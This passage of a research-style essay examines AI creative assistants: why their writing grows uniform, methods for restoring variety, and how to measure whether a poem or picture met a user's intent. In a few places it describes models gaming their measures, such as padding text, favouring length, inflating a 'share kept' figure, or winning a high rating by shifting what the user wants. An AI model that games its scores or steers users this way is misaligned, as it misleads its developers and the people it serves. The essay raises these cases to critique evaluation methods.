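The calculation so far takes the raters' preferences as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that those preferences already lean towards conventional writing, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They write the score of an answer $y$ as

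$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln P_0(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and $P_0(y)$ is how likely the original model was to write it, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters give typical answers extra credit.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities.

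When several answers are equally good, training on such scores makes the new probability of each one proportional to

$$P_0(y)^{\gamma}, \quad\text{where}\quad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\tau}$$

Suppose the original model rhymes 60% of the time and rhyming poems are no better than unrhymed ones. If $\alpha$ is 0.57 and $\tau$ is 0.1, then $\gamma$ is 6.7. Training raises the odds of a rhyming poem from 1.5:1 to about 15:1, so the trained model rhymes 94% of the time.

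That figure is only an illustration. The raters judged general helpfulness, not poems, and typical answers may have been clearer as well as more familiar, which matching for correctness wouldn't rule out. Still, the result means that adding more raters might not solve the problem, because they would probably like familiar text too.

Models also lose variety before preference training, when developers train them on sample answers. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the poems of one open model, Tulu 3, differed from each other at successive stages of its training, on a scale where 0 means identical. The original model scored 45.4%. Training on sample answers cut the score by more than half, to 20.8%, and preference training then reduced it to 10.8%.

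Researchers can sometimes trace a habit to particular texts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who studied why models so often write about lighthouses and someone called Elias. They traced the pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories that its developers had used in the later stages of training.

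Training does not always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, depending on the model and the data, output sometimes varied more than the texts it was supposed to match. It also found that further training on examples could correct output that varied too much or too little.

### Asking for several poems with their probabilities

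Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no new training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of asking for one. The researchers argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical answer to any prompt. When the prompt requests one joke, that answer is the best-known joke, but a typical list of jokes with their probabilities contains a range of them.

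In one test, the researchers asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". Three ordinary requests each produced a story in which a woman named Elara vanished and her side of the bed was cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

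| | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for five jokes. Asking for probabilities added little, though it seems to have helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had no general advantage over a plain request for many answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, where up to 100 answers were allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, at 93.8% against 92.4%.

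The assistant could write five poems and show the daughter only one, chosen at random, so that different families got different kinds of poem. But if the five included some that few people would like, she would be more likely to get one of those. Choosing at random makes the poems more varied across families without making hers any more likely to suit her.

### How alike the models' answers are

Jiang and colleagues provide the most widely discussed evidence of sameness. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from WildChat, gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8.

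Switching to another company's model didn't add much variety. Across the 25 models reported in most detail, the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case. Two Qwen models, both from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

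To judge whether a similarity of 0.8 is high, we need to know how similar two really different answers would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using Jiang and colleagues' data. They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among Jiang and colleagues' pairs, 61% exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So much, but not all, of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same request.

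Counting ideas shows how alike the answers are more clearly than comparing similarity scores does. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. The figure was 90.2% in the older models' answers, which Jiang and colleagues shared with them.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a crowd of human writers might do the same. Neither team had a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but gave up because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

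Answers from different companies' models seem to be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On requests for original uses for everyday objects, the distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The study took one answer per model for each request, so it doesn't show whether individual models repeat themselves more. It also doesn't cover models released in the autumn of 2026.

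### Training a model to vary its answers

Developers could reward variety directly. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) does this by using rare but good answers as the preferred examples in training. It reports about 75% more variety in stories, with similar quality scores. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds measures of novelty and surprise as well as diversity. Slocum and colleagues give variety its own weight, separate from the penalty for departing from the original model. In theory, one setting would make the model write spare and ornate poems in proportion to people's preferences, but quality began to fall before that point, and a compromise worked best.

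A method called DARLING, from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), sorts a batch of answers into groups with the same meaning and multiplies each answer's quality score by

$$D = \frac{G - g}{G - 1}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the batch and $g$ is the number in that answer's group. Suppose a model writes eight birthday poems, of which seven are tender and one is comic. $D$ is 1 for the comic poem and 1/7 for each tender one. If all eight are equally good, the comic poem earns seven times the reward, and training makes comic poems more likely.

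The DARLING paper reports gains in both quality and variety, but a later comparison was less favourable. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested DARLING against a method that rewards distance between answers and against their own method, which leaves the writing model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short hint for each request. Asked to describe the first thing a time traveller notices, and given the hint to focus on one object that shouldn't exist in that era, the writing model described an obsidian tablet with glowing metal in its cracks.

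They gave 100 open-ended requests to a small model, Qwen3-8B, and collected 64 answers to each. Quality and variety are scores out of 100:

| Training | Quality | Variety | Distinct answers out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 12.3 | 18.1 |
| Rewarding distance between answers | 87.5 | 26.0 | 37.1 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Hints from a second model | 88.2 | 31.2 | 39.5 |

The hints also worked on larger models that were not used in the training. They raised the number of distinct answers Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in 64 attempts from 2.8 to 28.5, and its quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3. However, a language model gave the quality scores, and surprise was one of its criteria, which probably favored a method designed to produce surprising answers.

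More importantly, the scores didn't depend on what any particular user wanted. If the assistant followed a hint to build the birthday poem around one unexpected object, it would be making a creative choice for the daughter. She might love the result, but neither the hint nor the reward for variety contains any information about her mother.

### When banning a habit creates another

The cheapest way to change a default is to tell the model what to avoid. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this on characters' names, using 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. Their measure is the chance that two characters picked at random share a name:

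$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

$N$ is the number of characters and $c_i$ is how many of them have name $i$. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six all have different names, the chance is 12 in 90, or about 13%.

Giving the models a list of banned names stopped them from using the names they had previously overused, but they then overused new ones. The share of names found in official registers also fell by more than half, because the models began inventing names.

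Another method worked much better. The model first writes a story with blanks for the names and then proposes several sets of names with probabilities. A program counts the names in earlier stories and favours sets the model has used less. This cut the average chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4%. The method works because it keeps a record across stories. An assistant that sees only the daughter's conversation can't tell whether it has already put tomatoes in many poems for other mothers.

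Web design has a similar problem. Playbooks' *frontend-aesthetics*, a guide based on a post by Anthropic, explains that models drift towards the most common choices in their training data. Anthropic calls this "distributional convergence". For web pages, these choices include the Inter font, purple gradients and standard grid layouts. Each is safe, but together they make a page that people recognise as AI-made.

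Anthropic responded with a set of instructions that Claude loads when someone asks for a web page. According to Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, these steer Claude away from system fonts, predictable purple gradients and stock components, and towards unexpected font pairings and asymmetrical layouts. The instructions, as reproduced in Mintlify's *frontend design*, also tell Claude to choose a clear direction, whether minimal or extravagant, and carry it out precisely.

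That should help more than a list of bans alone, because the model has to choose an aim. But new habits can still form. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, a commentary on Anthropic's design tool, quotes the tool's list of overused fonts. The list includes Inter and Roboto but also Fraunces, a decorative font that looks like the kind of distinctive choice the other instructions call for. It may have become a cliché because models picked it so often as the alternative.

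A café owner has more reason to care about this than the daughter does, because a café's website is supposed to look different from those of nearby cafés. A birthday poem can resemble a stranger's without either family knowing.

### What happens to people's finished work

People choose which AI ideas to keep and add their own, so models that repeat themselves don't necessarily make people's work more alike. The best-known early evidence that models do have this effect is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). As Patel and colleagues summarise it, judges found stories by writers with access to AI-generated ideas more creative and better written than stories by writers working alone. But those stories were also more similar to one another.

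Both results can come from the same cause. When a model suggests similar good ideas to two writers, both stories improve, but they also become more alike. Each writer has a good reason to accept the suggestion, and only someone who reads the whole set of stories notices the similarity. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a social dilemma.

Later experiments mostly agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Holzner and colleagues pooled six results on the diversity of people's ideas and found a large reduction with AI ($g = -0.86$, 95% CI −1.33 to −0.40). The 2026 meta-analysis *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* found only a small one. Six results are too few for a precise estimate, and the loss of diversity probably depends on how people use the AI. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, rewriting led to more similar ideas than questions did.

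The loss also seems avoidable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports less sameness when the AI took on varied personas. The evidence is tentative, because the study's second phase had limited statistical power and its conclusion rests on several analyses with results in the same direction. Two daughters who never used AI might still both rhyme "mother" with "other", and the paper warns against assuming that AI is the only cause of sameness in people's work.

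A default can also move some people further from their usual style than others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people in India and the United States write about culturally specific subjects, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions drew Indian writers towards American style, in both what they wrote and how they wrote it. The suggestions also saved American writers more time than Indian writers.

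Pooling preferences would probably produce this result if Indian writers are a minority in the training data or among the raters, though the experiment didn't test the cause. The loss is also more serious than a repeated character name, because an Indian daughter might get a fluent poem that leaves out how her family celebrates a seventieth birthday, and she might not notice the omission.

### Whether people override the default

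One reply is that a default does little harm, because anyone who dislikes it can ask for something else. Every assistant needs some default, since every poem has a style. A consistent default also lets people learn what to expect, and it gives someone who has no view about fonts a page that works. A user who wants matching verses for forty place cards would be annoyed if the assistant changed its style from card to card.

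Some people override defaults, like the WildChat user who kept revising Meredith Lexington's story. Users who can name a better font can also ask for it.

But people often seem to keep defaults they could easily change. The writers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment didn't have to accept any suggestion, yet the suggestions still changed their style. Most of the people whose conversations Maier and colleagues examined accepted the AI's rewrite. Neither experiment measured how often people override a default in everyday use.

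Asking for originality has only a limited effect. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers more varied by most measures. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which wasn't statistically significant. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but models' ideas as a whole stayed within a shared range and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

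A default is easier to override when the user can notice it. The daughter can hear rhyme, so she can ask for a poem without it. But she reads only her own poem, so she can't tell that the assistant puts a garden in most of its poems about mothers.

The people who run the assistant can see many poems at once, so they can find such habits more easily. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that companies can change the standing instructions or reword requests without effort from users. If the assistant also listed its main choices under the poem, the daughter could see which parts of the default she might want to change.

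## How to measure whether a creative output served the intent

A company that changes its assistant's default style needs to know whether the new poems suit people better than the old ones. To find out, it has to measure intent alignment, the degree to which an output, or the whole exchange, gave the person what they wanted from the work. Nobody can measure that from the poem alone, because the poem doesn't show what the daughter wanted. Researchers therefore measure things that are easier to observe: whether certain details appear, how much a model predicts people will like the poem, how the daughter rates it, and what she does with it.

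The choice of measure affects how assistants behave, because developers train models on scores they can compute. If a poem can score well without being what the user wanted, training will tend to produce poems like that.

### Checking for wanted details

The most direct measure is a checklist of what the output should contain. A person or a model checks each item, and the score is the share that passes. Researchers can also weight the items by importance, as with the garden, rhyme and stanzas on the daughter's list.

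For pictures, software can do the whole measurement. A language model turns the prompt into short questions, and a second model answers them about the picture. For the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door", the questions are whether there is a bicycle, whether it is red, whether there is a door, whether it is blue, and whether the bicycle is leaning against the door. A picture of a green bicycle leaning against a blue door passes four of the five, so it scores 0.8.

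If the picture has no bicycle, a question about the bicycle's colour makes no sense, but the second model may still answer "yes". More careful versions record which questions depend on others and automatically fail a question when one it depends on fails, so a picture of a blue door with no bicycle scores 0.4. A simpler version uses a single question, whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and takes the model's probability of answering "yes" as the score. This is quicker, but the developer can't tell from a low score what went wrong.

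The questions come from the prompt, so they test whether the picture matches the prompt, which may leave out most of what the person wanted. If someone types "a tree" hoping for a bare winter oak, a picture of a palm will still get a perfect score. Experimenters can avoid this problem by fixing the target in advance and checking for details that the request left out, as Hahn and colleagues and Pranav M R and colleagues did, but outside an experiment nobody has a full list of those details. The method fits the view that intent is a target, because it can only check for wishes that someone could have written down before the work began.

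It is also easy to game. Here is a couplet that passes the checks for tenderness, rhyme and the garden:

*Your garden blooms, your heart is kind,*
*At seventy, what peace you find.*

Three stanzas of that would get full marks on the daughter's original list. Similarly, an image generator trained to score well with a question-answering model could learn to make every object large and central, because that model would recognise large, central objects more reliably.

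Simple counts are even easier to inflate. *Beyond Productivity* (Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel, 2025) reviewed 173 evaluations of tools for creative work, published between 2015 and 2024. In 34 of them, researchers counted the ideas people produced. Another common measure was "elaboration", the amount of detail in a piece, which researchers often measured by word count, so padding a poem would raise its score.

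### Predicting which text people would prefer

A reward model scores a text without using a checklist. Researchers test the model on pairs of texts for which they already know people's preference. They count how often it scores the preferred text higher and compare that with random guessing, which would be right half the time.

The standard reward models in *Beyond Correctness* did barely better than that. The paper's test, WritingPreferenceBench, was meant to remove the clues that make such choices easy. Two creative-writing teachers outlined tasks in 51 categories, from eulogies to slogans, and a language model expanded the outlines into full requests. Twenty models then answered each request five times. After a filter removed texts with serious errors, trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant good enough to publish. To pair two texts, the researchers required agreement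 among the annotators and a gap of at least one point between the texts' scores. They ended up with 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, which they describe as matched for length.

Fourteen general-purpose language models chose the better text 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 52.7% for the four standard reward models. The best language model reached 68.7% in English, and models built to reason at length had no consistent advantage.

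The paper's summary gives a score of 81.8% for reward models that reason first. That is the English score of the best of the three models, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English.

The main results table also seems to contain a mistake. The English rows for two of the standard models, one for grading mathematics and a much larger general one, match in nine of ten figures, including the average and the standard deviation. Someone probably copied a row, in which case one model's real English score is missing. The overall 52.7% is an average of eight scores, so a ten-point error in one of them would shift it by only 1.25 points.

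The length matching is looser than it sounds. In English, the preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts explain much of that gap, but the medians still differ, at about 960 and 790 words.

For a birthday poem, the poetry scores matter most, but they come from very few pairs. Nearly all the English percentages are multiples of four, which implies about 25 pairs, and the Chinese ones imply about 11. The paper calls one model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry a catastrophic failure, but that score is two right answers out of eleven, and random guessing would do that badly about once in thirty attempts.

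A more basic limit is that the test measures shared taste. Each remaining pair has a right answer because pairs on which the annotators disagreed were left out, but one person's taste would matter most in those omitted pairs. One request is for a nostalgic poem about the old refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen. The annotators hadn't asked for the poem and had never seen the kitchen, so they could judge whether the poem was good but not whether it was what a grandchild wanted.

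### Three other tests of literary judgement

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used votes instead of annotators to compare stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt. Older stories had more time to collect votes, so the study used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. It also balanced the lengths, because the more popular story was longer in 65% of pairs.

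On 2,480 test pairs, the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time. Reward models trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%. Having a reward model reason first lowered its accuracy to 72%, although one might expect the opposite from the 81.8% in *Beyond Correctness*.

The researchers then had AI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used a trained reward model to pick the best and worst of each set. People chose the story it ranked highest 57% of the time and the one it ranked lowest 41% of the time. That is a modest result, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be much easier to tell apart than two random ones. A reward model that matches Reddit voters' preferences on human stories evidently loses much of its accuracy on AI stories, which are the ones a developer would want it to score.

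*STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task, in which models had to pick the preferred story over three rejected ones and guessing would be right 25% of the time. Across 1,133 sets of stories, the best existing model, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time, and a reward model the researchers trained was right 75.0% of the time. Several existing reward models scored below 25%, and one scored 14.9%, so it must have systematically favoured stories that the test counted as worse. Existing reward models also tended to prefer AI-written stories to human ones.

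The labels in this test came mostly from AI. Four language models ranked the stories, and people checked the result. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed, which the researchers measured with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{6}$$

Four stories make six pairs. $N_c$ is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, and $N_d$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $\tau$ is 0.67 if two models disagree about one pair and 0.33 if they disagree about two. The researchers left the ranking to people when the average $\tau$ fell below 0.6. In the other cases, the people checking could already see an AI verdict, so the test may partly reward models for agreeing with other models.

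In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters read a story's background and then chose between two continuations, for 500 pairs. A reward model trained to explain its choice matched their choices 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a standard reward model of the same size, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Test | Who decided which text was better | Guessing | Best general-purpose model | Best reward model |
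|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Correctness* (English) | Trained annotators | 50% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit voters | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| Xia and colleagues | AI models, checked by people | 25% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Screenwriters | 50% | 62.0% | 68.3% |

The results don't settle whether reasoning helps. A reward model's performance may depend more on how much training data it gets from the kind of reader whose preferences it has to predict. Fein and colleagues had more than 40,000 pairs from the same forum as their test, and their standard reward model did as well as any. Li and colleagues had about 4,000 pairs from screenwriters. All the general-purpose models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

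An unreliable judge can still improve a writing model. Li and colleagues used their reward model to train a story-writing model and compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. People preferred the trained model's stories in 59.1% of comparisons and Gemini's in 25.4%. Errors in individual verdicts partly cancel out over thousands of stories, provided they aren't all biased in the same direction.

When they do share a bias, training exaggerates it. Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on more than a million pairs of stories without balancing their lengths, and it usually picked the longer story. A writing model could then raise its score by writing longer pieces.

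Predicted preference best suits the view that the assistant should contribute its own judgement, because it estimates whether a poem is good without consulting the person who asked for it. A reward model trained on the daughter's choices would reflect her intent more closely, but personalising such models for text has so far brought only small gains.

### Asking the person

The daughter could say whether she got what she wanted, but researchers don't ask people this as often as one might expect. In the review by Cox and colleagues, 34 evaluations had people rate work they had made themselves, and 48 had experts or other outsiders rate it.

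The best-known questionnaire in this field is the Creativity Support Index, designed for tools such as drawing programs and word processors (Cherry and Latulipe, 2014, *Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index*). Fifty of the 173 evaluations used all or part of it. It covers six factors: enjoyment, exploration, expressiveness, immersion, collaboration, and whether the results were worth the effort. People rate their agreement with two statements per factor from 0 to 10, so each factor is scored out of 20.

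They then see every possible pair of factors, 15 in all, and say which of the two matters more for the task. The number of times they choose a factor becomes its weight:

$$\text{CSI} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{f=1}^{6} c_f\, s_f$$

Here $s_f$ is the total for factor $f$ and $c_f$ is the number of times the person chose that factor, from 0 to 5. The counts add up to 15, so perfect ratings give $15 \times 20 / 3 = 100$. Cherry and Latulipe suggest reading the result like a school grade, with an A above 90 and an F below 50.

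The daughter might fill it in like this after getting the poem about her father's tomatoes:

| Factor | Times chosen | Rating out of 20 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results worth the effort | 5 | 18 | 90 |
| Expressiveness | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Exploration | 3 | 14 | 42 |
| Enjoyment | 2 | 13 | 26 |
| Immersion | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Collaboration | 0 | Not applicable | 0 |

The products add up to 210, so the index is 70, a mediocre grade for a session that produced a poem she loves. The biggest single loss, about 11 of the 30 missing points, came from her not feeling very expressive while typing instructions. That is a fair criticism of the tool but has little to do with the poem. None of the twelve statements is about whether the result matched what she wanted. The closest one is about whether she was satisfied with what she got out of the tool.

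Her score could also be quite different another day. Cherry and Latulipe had 12 people sketch for half an hour with a simple drawing program and do it again three weeks later. The average index hardly changed, from 64.5 to 64.1, but each person's two scores correlated at only about 0.64. The index is therefore better for comparing tools across a group than for judging whether a tool served one person. Participants could sketch whatever they liked, so some of the change in individual scores may come from how each drawing turned out.

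The collaboration statements fit poorly when the partner is an AI, because they are about working with other people. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of comedians writing with language models, kept them to make its results easy to reproduce, but noted that they were less relevant. A later version, the Mixed-Initiative Creativity Support Index, is meant for tools in which either the person or the computer can take the initiative. *ID.8* (2023), which describes a program for making animated stories with AI, reprints its 18 questions. They leave out collaboration with other people and add one statement each about communicating with the system, steering it towards one's goals, being steered by it, and working with it as an equal. For four more questions, people place the result between two opposites.

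The statement about steering the system towards one's goals comes closest, in either questionnaire, to measuring intent alignment. In one of the *ID.8* studies, six people each spent a week making a story. They rated that statement 4.17 out of 7 on average, below the 5 that counts as a good experience, yet they were satisfied with their stories. Six people are too few to establish much, but this pattern is what we would expect if some of them came to like results they hadn't aimed for.

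The daughter would find it hard to answer one pair of opposites, which runs from "The story was what I was aiming for" to "The story outcome was unexpected", because her final poem was both. Someone who thinks intent is a target would want answers near the first end, while someone who thinks the assistant should contribute ideas might hope for answers near the second.

Researchers can also interpret the same answer in opposite ways. Participants in both *ID.8* studies gave an average rating of 3.5 out of 7 to the statement about the system steering them towards its own goals. The paper treats this low score as a sign that the program felt too much like a tool and not enough like a partner. Someone who thinks the person should make the creative decisions would consider the same score a good result.

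Ratings best fit the view that intent forms while the work is made, because the daughter judges the poem by what she wants at the end. This is also their weakness, because an assistant can get a high rating by changing what she wants.

An assistant can also score well on the index by being pleasant. *Understanding User Perceptions, Collaborative Experience and User Engagement* (2022) compared two versions of a design program, with the index's collaboration statements rewritten to be about the AI. The version whose AI communicated with users scored 80.9, and the version without communication scored 73.1. Users of the first version also agreed more strongly that they and the AI communicated well (an average of 8.26 against 6.34). Because that statement counts towards the index, an assistant could gain points by chatting more, without making a better design. Answers to different questions also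 tend to rise and fall together. In *Beyond Prompts* (2023), the correlations between six questions adapted from the index ranged from 0.43 to 0.79, so a good overall impression probably raises the scores on all of them.

### Watching what people do

People may exaggerate their satisfaction out of politeness, but they have less reason to be polite in how they edit a draft. Behaviour is also cheap to record, since a company can log millions of conversations without asking anyone a question. Common measures are the time a person takes, the number of messages they send, the drafts they abandon and the share of the assistant's text they keep. If a draft has $n$ words and the person deletes or replaces $d$ of them, the share kept is

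$$K = 1 - \frac{d}{n}$$

Some researchers measure how close in meaning the finished piece is to the assistant's suggestions, which gives the assistant credit for an idea even when the person has completely reworded it.

Usage numbers are hard to interpret. Cox and colleagues found 37 evaluations that reported how long people spent with a tool. Some treated a short time as a sign of efficiency, and others treated a long time as a sign of engagement. Researchers also interpreted the number of interactions both ways. Unless they say in advance whether a higher or lower number would count as success, almost any result can look like an improvement.

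Whether few edits are a good sign depends on what the assistant is for. They are if its job is to find out what the daughter wants and write it. But if it is supposed to help her write her own poem, a draft she completely rewrites may still have helped. And if people discover their intent through drafts, an abandoned draft can be the most useful one, as when the comic poem reminded her of her father's tomatoes.

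Users may also keep text because they have given up. A daughter who settles for the twelfth draft because she is tired and one who loves the first draft both have a $K$ of 1. A company could raise $K$ by making the text awkward to edit, or by having the assistant write so much that users don't read to the end. The log also usually ends when a user copies the poem, so it doesn't show whether she put it in the card.

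Davis and Rafner, whose drawing program records every stroke, recommend combining that data with the mixed-initiative questionnaire, an interview, and a session in which users look back over what they did. This would distinguish the happy daughter from the exhausted one, but it would lose the main advantage of logs, which is that they take none of her time.

### One poem, four verdicts

Suppose the daughter has finished the tomato poem, changing three of its 48 words. The table compares it with the first draft, whose tender, rhyming stanzas reminded her of the readings at her father's funeral. The figures are invented, except for the detail scores, which follow from the list she wrote before she started.

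| Measure | Tender first draft | Tomato poem |
|---|---|---|
| Details from her original list | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Predicted share of judges who prefer it to the other | 69% | 31% |
| Her own rating out of 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Share of the draft she kept | 0% | 94% |
| Drafts she had to read | 1 | 3 |

A developer who relied on the checklist or the reward model would conclude that the assistant should have stopped after one draft. The user's rating and the text she kept suggest that the tomato poem served her intent better. Counting drafts would again favour stopping early.

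Each measure also depends on choices that are easy to overlook, such as which list of checks to use. Three lists describing the same person on the same afternoon give the tomato poem different scores. It scores 0.3 on her original list. On a list drawn from her nine-word request, it scores 0.75, because it is a poem, is short and is about her mother, but doesn't mention a seventieth birthday. On a list drawn from her last instructions, it scores 1, because it is about her mother and the tomatoes and avoids jokes about growing old together.

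The share of text kept also depends on which drafts are counted. She kept 94% of the last draft, but only 20% of everything the assistant wrote for her (45 of 228 words), because she abandoned two earlier drafts of about 90 words each.

Her own rating is the best of these measures, because only she knows about the funeral readings. But she rated the poem a minute after reading it, at the end of a conversation that had led her to it, and before her mother had seen it.

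### What a better test would need

A better test would start with people who need something for a real occasion and have each of them judge the result. An expert who can tell whether a poem is good still can't tell whether it is what a daughter wanted to give her mother.

A user's rating of a poem means little without a comparison. If she gives it 9 out of 10, the assistant may have understood her, it may write poems that everybody likes, or she may rate everything generously. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could have her also rate a poem the assistant wrote for someone else. Maerten and colleagues did this with pictures and found that nearly half of the apparent benefit of personalisation was unrelated to the person's own taste.

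Suppose the daughter, $a$, and another participant, $b$, both need a poem for a mother's seventieth birthday. Each rates both poems, and $R_{ab}$ is $a$'s rating of the poem written for $b$. The benefit of having a poem written for oneself is then

$$F = \frac{(R_{aa} - R_{ab}) + (R_{bb} - R_{ba})}{2}$$

If the daughter rates her own poem 9 and the other participant's 6, and he rates his own 8 and hers 7, $F$ is 2. A generous marker adds the same amount to both ratings in one bracket, so the generosity cancels out. If one poem is better written, that raises one bracket and lowers the other by the same amount. A new model that improves every poem by one point leaves $F$ at 2, because the poems are better written but don't fit each person's intent any better.

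The daughter would reject a poem about a stranger's mother who drove lorries, which would make $F$ large for a trivial reason. The assistant should therefore write both of her poems about her own mother, using the same facts, but follow the other participant's wishes about tone and form in one of them. She might still prefer the poem that follows her own wishes because she spent twenty minutes working on it. To check for that, some participants could have the full conversation and then get a final draft that uses none of their answers about style.

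The test also needs a second rating after the work has been used. Part of the daughter's intent was the effect on her mother, which she could only guess at on the day she wrote the poem. A later rating would also help show whether the assistant had talked her into something. In Simon's experiments, preferences that shifted during a decision returned to their starting point within a week, so a rating two weeks after the party should be late enough. She should rate both poems again, because a happy party might make her fonder of anything connected with it.

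A fall from 9 to 6 would still be hard to interpret, because her mother may have disliked the poem or may have been tired that evening. For low-stakes work such as party invitations, researchers could randomly choose which version each person sends and compare the results across many parties, but few people would agree to that for their mother's card.

Such a test would be slow, but its size would be manageable. If $F$ varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 2 points, researchers would need about 126 pairs of people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of half a point. That is far too expensive to repeat for every new version of an assistant, but a company could run the test occasionally to find out which of its cheaper measures give similar results, and for what kind of work. For example, the share of text kept might predict people's later ratings well for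 invitations but not at all for poems inside a card.

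## Rules for deciding who settles what the request left open

Developers can't wait for a test like that. People ask AI assistants for birthday poems every day, and each time someone or something has to choose the tone and form. OpenAI and Anthropic have published instructions to their models that are relevant to these choices, and researchers have built stricter rules into tools for making videos and commissioning art.

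### What the laboratories tell their assistants

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and includes sample replies marked as good or bad. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully match it yet. The company revised the October 2025 text on 18 August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list changes about teenagers, false premises and the assistant's own limits, plus a few unspecified small ones. None of the listed changes concerns creative work.

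In the October text, OpenAI tells the assistant to aim for "delightful surprise" and take some risks, because the safest option is often dull. A user who wants a witty name for a podcast about Las Vegas property should get ideas like "The House Always Wins". OpenAI marks "vegas living" as a bad answer because it is a cliché. For a tweet about a Mother's Day discount on baked goods, the assistant should write three versions in different tones, then ask about the brand.

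That is close to the view that an assistant should contribute judgement of its own, but OpenAI makes the instruction easy to override. Creativity is one of its guidelines, the lowest level of authority, which even a user's implied wishes can override. For example, asking the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly cancels the guideline against swearing. If the daughter pasted in three plain, earnest verses from earlier birthdays, the assistant should infer that she wants the new one in the same style.

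Other defaults apply unless an explicit instruction overrides them. One is that an assistant asked to translate, annotate or reformat a text should change nothing else. In a chat, it can still recommend other changes.

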